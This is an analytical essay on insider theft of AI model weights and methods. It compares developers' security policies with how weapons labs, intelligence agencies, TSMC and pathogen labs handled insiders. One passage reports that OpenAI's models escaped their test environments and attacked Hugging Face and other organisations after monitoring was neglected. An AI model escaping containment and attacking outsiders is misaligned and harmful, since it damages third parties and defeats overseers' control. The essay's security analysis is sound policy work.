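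The inequality leaves out some reasons to spend more. Customers and investors may punish a company for a public breach, and its leaders may care about the harm for its own sake. A developer also bears more of the loss when a training method is stolen than when weights are, because it loses its lead. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic expected its security standard to take roughly 5–10% of employees, or 150 to 300 people at a company of 3,000. Given these reasons, the argument implies that developers will spend too little on security, especially for weights, but not that they will spend nothing.

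### The warnings of 2024

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers for an investigation it coordinated with the State Department. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that some staff worked on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks. Others ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision.

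One insider recounted a conversation in which a lab's security official dismissed the risk of Chinese theft because no Chinese model on the public leaderboards matched the lab's own work. A state would be unlikely to advertise a stolen model. The story is second-hand and concerns one unnamed official, but it is a clear example of someone estimating d from the thefts they could see.

Edouard Harris, Gladstone's technology chief, went further and said that American AI work was "just being stolen on a routine basis", but he gave no examples. To protect its sources, Gladstone didn't say which problem it had found at which company, so readers couldn't tell whether the laptops and the complacent official were at the same lab. Google DeepMind replied that safety had always been central to its work, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond. The State Department said Gladstone's assessment was one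 source among many and didn't necessarily represent the government's views.

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that developers were then inventing the methods behind the most powerful future systems, so a company that waited to tighten security until it had such a system would protect the weights after losing the methods. He also pointed out that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI lab, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4.

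Aschenbrenner said he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security badly inadequate against foreign spies and sent it to some board members after a security incident. He said the company later told him the memo was a major reason for firing him. OpenAI said his security concerns hadn't led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its defenses.

Gladstone and Aschenbrenner were both campaigning for much stricter security, and neither documented a theft. Their accounts are better evidence that some staff and managers treated the risk casually than that anyone stole anything.

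### Staff warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI employees argued to top executives and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease, according to sources in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne in autumn 2026. Some employees came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

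Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, made the same point publicly. He wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's most dangerous adversaries. He was describing the whole industry and had no obvious reason to flatter or attack a rival, but this is still one former employee's view of what executives were thinking.

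Reuters' sources also said that nobody had regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments where OpenAI tests its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters that its internal tools now get regular reviews. The sources acknowledged that extra controls would take engineering time and slow the work, and might complicate plans to sell shares to the public. The relatively open research culture also helped the company recruit.

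In September, the New York Times reported on a different dispute, in an article that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organizations, two employees emailed executives because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no new safeguards.

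That dispute was about what a model might do during a test, not about staff or spies stealing one, but the executives had to make the same choice between a safeguard and a release date. The evidence is stronger than in the Reuters story because the Times's reporters saw the messages rather than relying on people's memories of a meeting.

The Times also spoke to independent researchers who had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and other flaws that would have let them see the company's code. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI had acted much faster on Hacktron's report, so its response seems to have varied from case to case. According to a summary in The Straits Times (2026), which carried the same article, OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

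OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company is among the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security program working. The company had begun to act. In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive who had taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to that work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

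OpenAI describes a security sprint that is probably the same effort. In a sprint, many engineers spend a short period looking for weaknesses and fixing them. OpenAI says 25% of its "product" engineers took part. In November, it announced that it was preparing another sprint, in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, would attack OpenAI's defenses using OpenAI's models. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI hadn't set a start date. OpenAI also plans to more than quadruple its rewards for reports of critical flaws.

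The August effort is good evidence that management's priorities had changed, because assigning a quarter of a group of engineers to security is a large commitment. The sprints should help most against software flaws like the ones Hacktron used. They will do less about the staff's original complaint unless the engineers also reduce what each employee can read. That requires decisions from research managers and maintenance long after a sprint ends.

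The timing of OpenAI's security changes fits the inequality. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest run on hold. Months earlier, executives had been unwilling to delay a release for better monitoring. A loss probably seemed remote to them until their own models publicly caused one. No comparable theft of weights has come to light, so managers deciding on insider defenses haven't had the same shock.

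### What the published policies promise

Large developers publish policies that tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous AI abilities. These policies are among the few documents in which a company says in advance which kinds of thieves it plans to stop.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the blog AI Lab Watch, a "High" rating in any of the three triggers security controls, but the framework left the response to the top rating, "Critical", for later. The critique's author wished OpenAI had said, as Anthropic had, which attackers it planned to withstand and which it didn't. The author also wanted a firm principle, perhaps that even staff would find it very hard to download the weights. Without either, an employee can't tell whether the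 policy treats a colleague with access to the weights as a threat.

In May, OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which its announcement describes as an explanation of how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Both cover insiders in general terms. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

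The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended roughly RAND's security level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or hacking, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, so a model could become able to help someone build a biological weapon before the framework recommended security meant to stop a dishonest employee. Google also warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

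Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 dealt with insiders mainly by limiting their number. Only a core research team would have access to a high-risk model, and only a small group of experts to a critical-risk one. Meta promised to protect critical-risk models from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which lets it weigh security against delay. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 said the company's security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Read literally, this covers a dishonest engineer acting alone, which makes it a broader promise than Anthropic's. In the same month, xAI accused Xuechen Li of copying its confidential files.

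### How Anthropic's exclusions changed

Anthropic has been the most specific about insiders, so readers can trace how its promises changed. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. For ASL-3, the company promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal model weights and that states couldn't do so without significant expense.

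The second version, in October 2024, no longer made that promise about states. Under its April 2025 text, Anthropic still aimed to make weights "highly protected against non-state attackers". The only insiders explicitly outside the standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). With the October 2024 update, Anthropic also listed plans to set up several clearance levels, divide staff access to training techniques as well as weights, reward people for reporting risks, and sweep its offices for listening devices. It called these descriptions non-binding.

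On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, whether or not a state had compromised them. The footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider, regardless of skill, as one who has access to systems that process the weights or can request it for a limited time. A "basic" insider lacks such access. Anthropic promised strong controls only against basic insiders, which left out the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's third security level does cover sophisticated insiders, despite having a similar number to ASL-3.

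Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections eight days later. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. He also thought the exclusion might apply to a large share of technical staff. Critics and Anthropic staff later disagreed about whether it also applied to people at the cloud companies that host the models. One critic guessed that a narrow reading would exclude 50 to 100 people and a wide one 2,000 to 3,000. If each person has a 0.1% risk of being compromised in a year, then by Nevo's arithmetic the chance that at least one of them is compromised is about 5–10% on the narrow reading and 86–95% on the wide one.

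The company's policy excluded states that specifically target it, on the grounds that testing should confirm that the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. This is plausible for a government that already has weapons scientists, but much less so for an ordinary employee, who could post the weights online for people with no such resources. The footnote doesn't give a separate reason for excluding insiders. Anthropic staff have argued that companies already have a selfish interest in vetting people with access and keeping their number small, and that the main danger from models of that generation came from individuals and small terrorist groups. That interest is real, but it is the left side of the first inequality, without the harm to others.

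In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July 2026 version explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

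Anthropic recommends stricter security for the whole industry than it commits to on its own, and the difference is largest for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. For these models, it recommends that developers have security roughly at RAND's fourth level and make a strong case that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it can't commit to this standard alone. Its own plans include ambitious security research projects, which it had launched by April 2026, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for worrying conduct by people or models.

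Logs may catch an insider, but they don't stop one with the right access from acting, so Anthropic's own plan is weaker on insiders than its advice to others, as the company openly acknowledges. Its argument also has a drawback that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) identified in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* before the rewrite. When several companies measure their risk against their competitors, they can all lower their standards together. A binding rule for every developer would address both concerns, and Anthropic says it favors such a rule.

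The 2026 policy also gives staff a better route for complaints than the one OpenAI's employees described. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, choose between several recipients, and are protected from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on the reports. But the process covers breaches of the policy, so it may not cover an employee's concern about a weakness the policy openly accepts, such as a trusted colleague's access to the weights.

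### How secure the companies are

No developer has published enough for outsiders to work out its RAND security level. Lisa Thiergart, who in May 2025 co-led a group of about 40 people from across the industry working on level 5 security, gave the most direct estimate. She thought most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving toward level 3, a few advanced ones might have started on parts of level 4, and some others were much further behind. She added that model weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops.

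If she was right, most developers in spring 2025 weren't yet ready for the insiders in RAND's third class of attacker. Her contacts make her better informed than most outsiders. But she presented this as a personal estimate, didn't say which companies were at which level, and was arguing for more investment in the security her group worked on. Companies have also hired a lot of security staff since she gave the estimate in May 2025.

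She thought companies might stop short of the higher levels even if they wanted to reach them, because the extreme compartmentalization of secret government programs would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI developers and government clearances take too long. She considered C in the inequality too high for the measures governments already use, and wanted new measures with a lower C.

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 54%, so companies lost many of their points on commitments that at least one competitor had already made. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate"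 often made it unclear what a company would do.

These scores cover far more than security, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a company had documented a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and that documented commitments may not match actual practice. A company would therefore score well on written promises it ignored, and excellent defenses would not raise its score if it didn't disclose them.

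Companies have a fair reason to hide details that would help a thief. Anthropic's 2025 standard called for independent tests by expert attackers, but required the company to share the findings only with its own management. Under the 2026 policy, the company also hires an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked. The AI Lab Watch critique suggests a compromise: a developer can say publicly that skilled testers tried a particular kind of attack and failed. For example, a developer could say that a tester posing as a dishonest researcher with ordinary access had failed, without revealing how it caught the tester.

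## How other secret or sensitive research organizations handled the conflict

Nuclear weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies, chipmakers and pathogen laboratories faced this conflict long before AI developers did. Their skilled staff work best when they can talk freely and access whatever they need. All of these organizations restricted some of this talk and access, usually after an insider had exposed a weakness, and some restrictions worked much better than others.

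### Compartments and an open colloquium at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build an atomic bomb in World War II, kept information in strict compartments. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, workers learned only what they needed to know, could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and couldn't travel between sites without Groves's permission. Scientists, who were used to exchanging ideas freely, rebelled against these rules.

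Scientists won an exception at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Groves had planned to make them uniformed military officers, but he backed down when many of his potential recruits objected (Department of Energy, *Scientists and Security*). Instead, Groves and James Conant, a science adviser to President Roosevelt, made the civilian director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, responsible for secrecy among his staff "as well as their families" (*Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, 1943). Groves kept the right to militarize the laboratory later, which gave Oppenheimer a good reason to enforce the rules.

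Oppenheimer accepted tight controls on what left Los Alamos in return for free discussion inside it. Staff could read any document that would help them work more effectively, and nobody regulated conversation, though managers urged people to think before they spoke. The scientists held a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves also banned some topics, including production schedules at other sites, even though the laboratory needed that information.

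At least four people at Los Alamos spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came with the British team and passed on detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, independently supplied information that confirmed and added to what Fuchs had sent. David Greenglass was an Army machinist. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) reports that the fourth spy, Army technician Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019.

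Groves's compartments did limit how many people could do this kind of damage. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff report for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that about 200,000 people had worked on the American, British and Canadian projects, but only a few hundred could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information of vital importance. Many of the rest didn't know they were working on a bomb.

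The study described four spies among those few hundred, including two who had worked mainly in Canada. If "a few hundred" means 400, that is 1%, between the 2% and 0.1% that Nevo uses to illustrate how a few untrustworthy people can defeat a long access list. The comparison is rough, because congressional staff had no proof that one of the four, Bruno Pontecorvo, had passed on anything before he fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, and they didn't include Hall. The Soviet Union was also a wartime ally with many sympathizers. Still, a list cut by more than 99% included several spies.

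It's harder to say how much the colloquium contributed. Fuchs belonged to the theoretical group at the center of the work, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that nobody had withheld any Los Alamos information from him. He would have known most of that information without attending the colloquium. He had also worked in New York on a method of enriching uranium before moving to Los Alamos in August 1944, so he carried the secrets of one compartment into another, as AI researchers do when they change projects.

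Groves's rule against technicians had mixed results. Greenglass testified to learning things far beyond his assigned work, so the rule didn't stop information from reaching the machine shop. But when a Soviet official asked him for a formula describing the bomb's explosive lenses, he couldn't supply it. After his courier collected papers from both him and Fuchs on one trip, the Soviet side wanted another visit to Fuchs but not to Greenglass. The rule excluded some of the people who could betray least from discussions that were still fully open to the scientists who understood the secrets.

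The laboratory's other defenses were visible and strict, including two fences, floodlights, colored badges and censored mail. Patrols confiscated about thirty unsecured documents a week, mostly because scientists forgot to lock them up. But Groves's security force never caught a spy at Los Alamos, the historian Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?*. Fuchs had a reputation for following security rules scrupulously. According to *Spies*, a history from Los Alamos, the FBI identified him years later with the help of decrypted Soviet cables. British police arrested him in 1950, but prosecutors never charged Hall.

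The Manhattan Project relied on Britain's vetting of Klaus Fuchs, and AI developers face the same risk when they rely on outside partners to vet people. The British government had German police reports calling Fuchs a communist but couldn't check them. It assured the Americans that he was trustworthy, and they accepted this without further inquiry. Congressional staff thought wartime urgency was the largest single cause of such lapses, because the project had to hire tens of thousands of people before anyone could investigate them properly.

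One estimate is that the spies saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. Wellerstein thinks the saving is very hard to measure, because Soviet scientists redid the work and didn't fully trust what the spies sent. Neither account settles whether the open discussions at Los Alamos saved the United States more time than they saved the Soviet Union. The Los Alamos scientists certainly believed they needed the discussions, and the bomb was ready in a little over two years.

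### The weapons laboratories after Wen Ho Lee

After the Cold War, the American weapons laboratories welcomed more outsiders. Between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, the number of foreign visitors to the main laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900 a year, and the number from countries the government considered sensitive rose from 500 to over 1,600. Spending on counterintelligence (finding and stopping foreign spies) fell almost continuously.

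In the late 1990s, investigators looking into how China had learned about an American warhead focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born US citizen at Los Alamos. They found that he had moved weapons-design programs from the secure computer network to an open one and copied them to portable tapes. The laboratory fired him in March 1999. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offenses that December, but never with spying for China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one offense, mishandling defense information. The judge apologized for how the government had treated him.

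Lee's copying showed that one employee could carry a large set of weapons programs across the boundary between two networks. The investigation also showed the danger of starting with a suspect. Many Asian American scientists believed that investigators had picked Lee because of his ancestry, and some boycotted the laboratories' recruiters.

Ten days after Lee's dismissal, President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to review the laboratories. A four-member panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months for the board's report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999). The board made clear that the panel had no mandate to decide whether particular acts of espionage had taken place, so the findings concern how the Energy Department ran the laboratories, not how much they lost to spying.

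The panel found serious security failures at Department of Energy laboratories. At one time, the public could find designs for advanced nuclear weapons on library shelves at Los Alamos. Staff at one site had connected 2,750 of 3,000 unclassified computer terminals to a classified network, and the problem lasted 31 months. A broken doorknob that gave access to sensitive areas took 45 months to fix. Some employees with security clearances reported to foreign scientists on temporary assignments. Nextgov's summary of the findings, *Report berates DOE lab security* (1999), adds that officials were still telling the panel about gaps in network security a few weeks before publication.

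The panel blamed scientists' attitudes, including an arrogance that came from working on problems few administrators could follow, but it blamed management at least as much. The Energy Department had had nine secretaries in 22 years, and laboratory officials had learned to wait for the reforming ones to leave. The Sandia laboratory had answered to nine security offices. Senior officials usually said "It depends" when panel members asked whom they reported to.

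The panel recommended putting weapons work under a new, largely independent agency, and Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration within months. In May 2000, shortly after the agency opened, two hard drives with nuclear secrets went missing at Los Alamos. They turned up over a month later in an area that investigators had already searched twice.

The Energy Department responded with a crackdown. John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary who led a commission on the laboratories, describes its effects in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Officials applied many of the measures to the whole department, including laboratories that did no secret work. Morale fell, especially at the three weapons laboratories, where staff saw the rules as arbitrary. Scientists came to believe security officers cared more about proving compliance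 than protecting secrets, while the officers didn't trust scientists without detailed rules. Congress had also ordered polygraph tests for thousands of staff, and the dispute over them led to the National Research Council's skeptical 2003 review.

Hamre's commission drew on visits and discussions, which are better evidence of how staff felt than of how much research the country lost. For a later shutdown at Los Alamos, official estimates of the cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. The laboratory's director stopped almost all work in July 2004 because two computer disks seemed to be missing, and some work did not resume for months. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that staff had only made barcode labels for them.

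Hamre argued for protecting a few sensitive "islands" well instead of applying the same rules across an "ocean" of ordinary research. He also wanted each laboratory's director to be in charge of both science and security, and accountable for both. The new agency had made that harder by leaving the laboratories with two counterintelligence programs under separate chiefs. Reorganizing had been the easiest reform to pass into law, but in 2014 a panel appointed by Congress concluded that the agency still hadn't achieved what its founders intended.

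### Intelligence agencies after Snowden

American intelligence agencies deliberately began sharing more information after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks found that agencies had kept relevant facts from each other, and urged them to replace a "need to know" culture with a "need to share" culture. The agencies put far more reports on networks that staff across the government could search. In 2010 an Army analyst, Chelsea Manning, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from one of these networks and gave them to WikiLeaks.

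Edward Snowden had even wider access. He worked in Hawaii for contractors of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and for part of that time he was a systems administrator. Administrators maintain computers and move files between them, so they often have powers that analysts don't. Snowden could browse large parts of the agency's internal network and copy files to portable storage without anyone else's approval. He used an automated program to collect many of the files. Reuters reported that his site hadn't yet installed the agency's newest software for detecting insider threats.

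In June 2013 journalists began publishing stories based on documents Snowden had given them. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, which a federal appeals court later found unlawful. A congressional committee said Snowden had removed about 1.5 million documents, a figure he disputes. People still disagree about whether the disclosures were justified, but a foreign spy could have used the same weakness in the agency's defenses just as well.

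Within weeks, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for administrators. Someone who wanted to move data to removable media, for example, would need a colleague's approval. In August he said the NSA would also cut its roughly 1,000 systems administrators by about 90% and automate much of their work. The cuts would make the two-person rule easier to apply, since fewer administrators would make fewer requests for colleagues to review.

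The agency struggled to finish the reforms it had announced. In 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the agency still hadn't effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully put the two-person controls in place. That August, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home huge quantities of secret files over about twenty years. He took many of them before the new rules, but some after.

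Jack Teixeira later leaked secrets without needing an administrator's powers. He was a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who helped maintain computer networks at an intelligence unit, and his job required a top-secret clearance because those systems carried top-secret material. From 2022 he used his own account to read intelligence reports and shared their contents with friends on Discord, a chat service. At first he typed out passages, then he posted photographs of printed pages. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21.

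Requiring a second person to approve copying files to a disk did not stop someone from reading a report and writing down what it said. The other ways of taking information out needed controls too, and paper was an obvious one. The Air Force's inspector general found that the unit had no controls on printing. People sometimes worked alone for hours on night shifts. Leaders had also encouraged network staff to attend intelligence briefings to understand why their work mattered, which blurred the limits on what they needed to know.

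Supervisors caught Teixeira taking notes from secret material in September 2022, and in October they told him to stop exploring intelligence unrelated to his job. In January 2023 someone saw him looking at unrelated intelligence again. Several people knew at least part of this but didn't report it fully to security officers. The inspector general concluded that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a court sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

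The case is a warning for AI developers, which employ many people to keep clusters and networks running. An engineer who repairs the storage system may not need to read the research stored there, and encryption can often prevent them from doing so. It is harder to get a manager who has twice told someone to stop reading other teams' work to report it to the security team.

### TSMC and the 2-nanometer case

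Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, arguably resembles an AI developer more than the weapons laboratories do. It is a private company with commercial rivals, and much of its advantage is know-how. Making an advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps, and engineers learn by trial and error which temperatures, gases and timings produce the most working chips. These settings, like those of a training run, can fit in a short file.

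TSMC controls this information more strictly than most AI developers seem to. It has long restricted camera phones and personal storage devices in its plants. It also checks what people carry in and out, and gives staff access to files according to their jobs. Employees register valuable know-how in an internal trade-secret system, so that the company can show in court what a secret was, who created it and how it was protected. Google had trouble showing some of this when Linwei Ding's lawyers attacked its labeling of documents.

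A chipmaker has to share a good deal with its equipment suppliers about what their machines must do. One such supplier is Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company whose machines coat, etch and clean silicon wafers (Fortune, 2025). Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he took a marketing job at Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary, and he stayed in touch with former colleagues.

Chen repeatedly asked two of them for confidential information from the second half of 2023 until the first half of 2025, according to prosecutors quoted by the Taipei Times (2026). The information was meant to help Tokyo Electron assess and improve its etching machines so that it could win more orders for TSMC's 2-nanometer process, then TSMC's most advanced. The material included photographs of trade secrets. Taiwanese news reports said engineers had opened files on company laptops away from the plant and photographed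 the screens with their own phones.

A ban on phones inside a factory can't stop people from photographing files they can open at home. Blocking USB drives doesn't help either, since nobody copies a file. But opening a file leaves a record on the company's servers. TSMC detected irregularities in an internal investigation and went to the authorities on July 8, 2025. Prosecutors questioned suspects later that month and indicted three people in August.

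TSMC therefore took about a year and a half to two years to notice, no faster than Google was with Ding. It then acted much more quickly than Google, going to the authorities before the suspects knew anyone was looking, whereas Google interviewed Ding and left him time to copy his files again.

In April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. It also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but suspended the fine for three years, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. Five people received prison terms, including three other former TSMC employees, according to The Standard. The judge said Chen was believed to have used his relationships with former colleagues to get the secrets, WOKV reports. The defendants could appeal.

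Ten years is more than ten times Ding's sentence, partly because the laws differ. In 2022 Taiwan extended its National Security Act to cover theft of "national core key technologies", a government list that includes advanced chipmaking. Prosecutors could therefore treat the secrets as a matter of national security even though a private company owned them and the recipient came from a friendly country. Such a law may deter people who expect to be caught, but it did not speed up detection.

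### Pathogen laboratories after the anthrax letters

Biologists have traditionally shared samples as freely as AI researchers share code. A laboratory that had isolated an interesting strain would send it to others that asked. Before 2001, American rules on the most dangerous pathogens, known as select agents, mostly covered shipping. A laboratory that had a strain but didn't ship it could largely decide who worked with it.

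In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five. After a seven-year investigation, the FBI attributed them to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's main biodefense laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, but in 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where they came from.

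In 2002, long before the FBI settled on a suspect, Congress passed a law that requires every laboratory with select agents to register and everyone who works with the agents to undergo a security risk assessment. Applicants give fingerprints and answer questions about crimes, drugs and mental health, and the FBI searches government databases for criminal records and links to terrorism. People with certain histories can't have access. The FBI later began repeating some of the searches about every six months.

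After the FBI named Ivins, officials asked whether all these laboratories should adopt a personnel reliability program, the more intrusive system that protects nuclear weapons. Such programs can include psychological tests, polygraphs, credit checks and a full review of medical records. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside advisers to the government, recommended against a national program in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009).

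Board members found very little evidence that the extra tests could identify dangerous insiders. They agreed, for example, that someone deep in debt might sell a pathogen, but nobody had an objective way to judge reliability from a credit report, and debts vary greatly for innocent reasons because laboratories employ graduate students as well as professors. Board members also feared that the most talented young scientists would choose a field with fewer rules. If this slowed work on vaccines, the program could do more harm than a dangerous insider would.

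The board preferred to rely on supervisors who knew their staff well and colleagues who were willing to report worrying behavior. People it consulted often called this the best defense. It would cost little, but the board had no better evidence for it than for the tests it rejected. Scientists who run laboratories would also be likely to favor an approach that left the matter to them. Imperiale's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* also records a general lack of support for a two-person rule, which would have kept scientists from working alone.

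The board made a weak argument that the low failure rate on the government's assessment, under 1% of applicants, was a sign that institutions were already screening people well. Hardly anyone in any group of scientists would fail a test for terrorists and fugitives. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) noted that people accused or convicted in several major espionage and terrorism cases had already passed their screening. Ivins kept his access to dangerous pathogens until late 2007, five years after Congress passed the new law.

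The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity wrote its advice without a briefing on how the Army had judged Ivins's reliability. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later read his records with a court's permission. It concluded that he had a long history of psychological disturbance, which would have made him ineligible for a clearance if the Army had known about it. He had signed forms allowing the Army to get some of these records, but it hadn't followed up properly. The panel knew whom it was studying, and its chairman had advised the FBI on the case, so hindsight may have made the signs seem more obvious than they were at the time. Even so, its findings support reading the information an employer already has before asking staff for more.

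The government eventually compromised. The board had suggested shortening the list of select agents or dividing it by level of danger, and in 2012 officials created a top tier for the worst pathogens, including anthrax. Laboratories must assess people's suitability before giving them access to this tier and continue to assess them afterwards. This is close to Hamre's idea of well-protected islands. Most other researchers still need only the basic check, so they were spared the extra scrutiny they had feared.

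### What AI developers can borrow

AI developers can't copy any of these systems whole, because each depends on conditions that they mostly lack.

| | Weapons laboratories | Intelligence agencies | TSMC | Pathogen laboratories | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law make the information secret? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Who vets the staff? | Government | Government | Company | Government and employer | Company |
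| How long is the main asset useful? | Decades | Days to decades | Years | Indefinitely | Months to years |
| Can someone count what is missing? | Material, but not designs | No | Wafers, but not know-how | Only roughly | No |
| Can staff join a rival? | Hardly ever | Hardly ever | Yes, sometimes after a delay | Yes, and most share openly | Yes, often within days |

Legal classification makes the greatest difference after a leak. Teixeira got 15 years for sharing secrets with his friends, and prosecutors didn't have to prove that he had harmed a competitor or that the Air Force had guarded the reports carefully. An AI developer has to prove that it owned a trade secret and took reasonable steps to protect it. Classification also settles arguments inside an organization because trained officials use written guides to decide what is secret. A developer can write its own guide, but someone has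 to update it as new methods appear.

AI developers' lack of government clearances matters less than it may seem. Snowden, Martin and Teixeira all had clearances, and the wartime project had cleared Fuchs. Clearing people doesn't make it safe to give many of them access, and it is slow. If a clearance takes nine months and the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a method will have lost more than half its value in saved computing before a new researcher is allowed to read about it.

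Weapons laboratories can tolerate such delays because a warhead design stays dangerous for decades, and a project will still exist after the years it takes to build a secure facility for it. TSMC also keeps developing and selling a manufacturing process for several years. An AI developer may start, merge and abandon projects within a few months, and each change affects who needs to see what. It therefore needs compartments that managers can change in an afternoon, with access that ends automatically when someone leaves a project.

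Weapons laboratories have a second line of defense because an inventory can reveal the theft of physical material. This defense is far from perfect. After the war, a scientist named Sanford Simons left Los Alamos with a small sample of plutonium as a souvenir. But a thief who copies model weights leaves the original untouched, so there is no loss for an inventory to reveal. Pathogens are more like weights than like plutonium. A researcher can grow a large amount from a tiny sample, so counting vials won't show whether anyone has taken some.

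Model weights are easier to protect than pathogens in two ways. Unlike frontier models, most select agents also exist in nature, so even a perfectly guarded laboratory can't keep them from everyone. A developer can also record every authorized copy of its weights and limit how fast data leaves its network, and neither measure works for bacteria. Developers should therefore be able to control copies better than biologists can, but they have no such advantage in protecting ideas.

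AI researchers' freedom to join a rival is probably the hardest difference to deal with. An American weapons designer has no domestic competitor to go to and would commit a serious crime by working for a foreign one. TSMC's experience is more relevant. Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher there, left in 2009 and was working for Samsung by 2011. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order keeping him away from Samsung until the end of that year. By then he had been at Samsung for four years, and it had largely caught up with TSMC. In November 2025 TSMC sued another former executive, Lo Wei-jen, who had joined Intel soon after retiring. Intel denied that he had brought any secrets with him.

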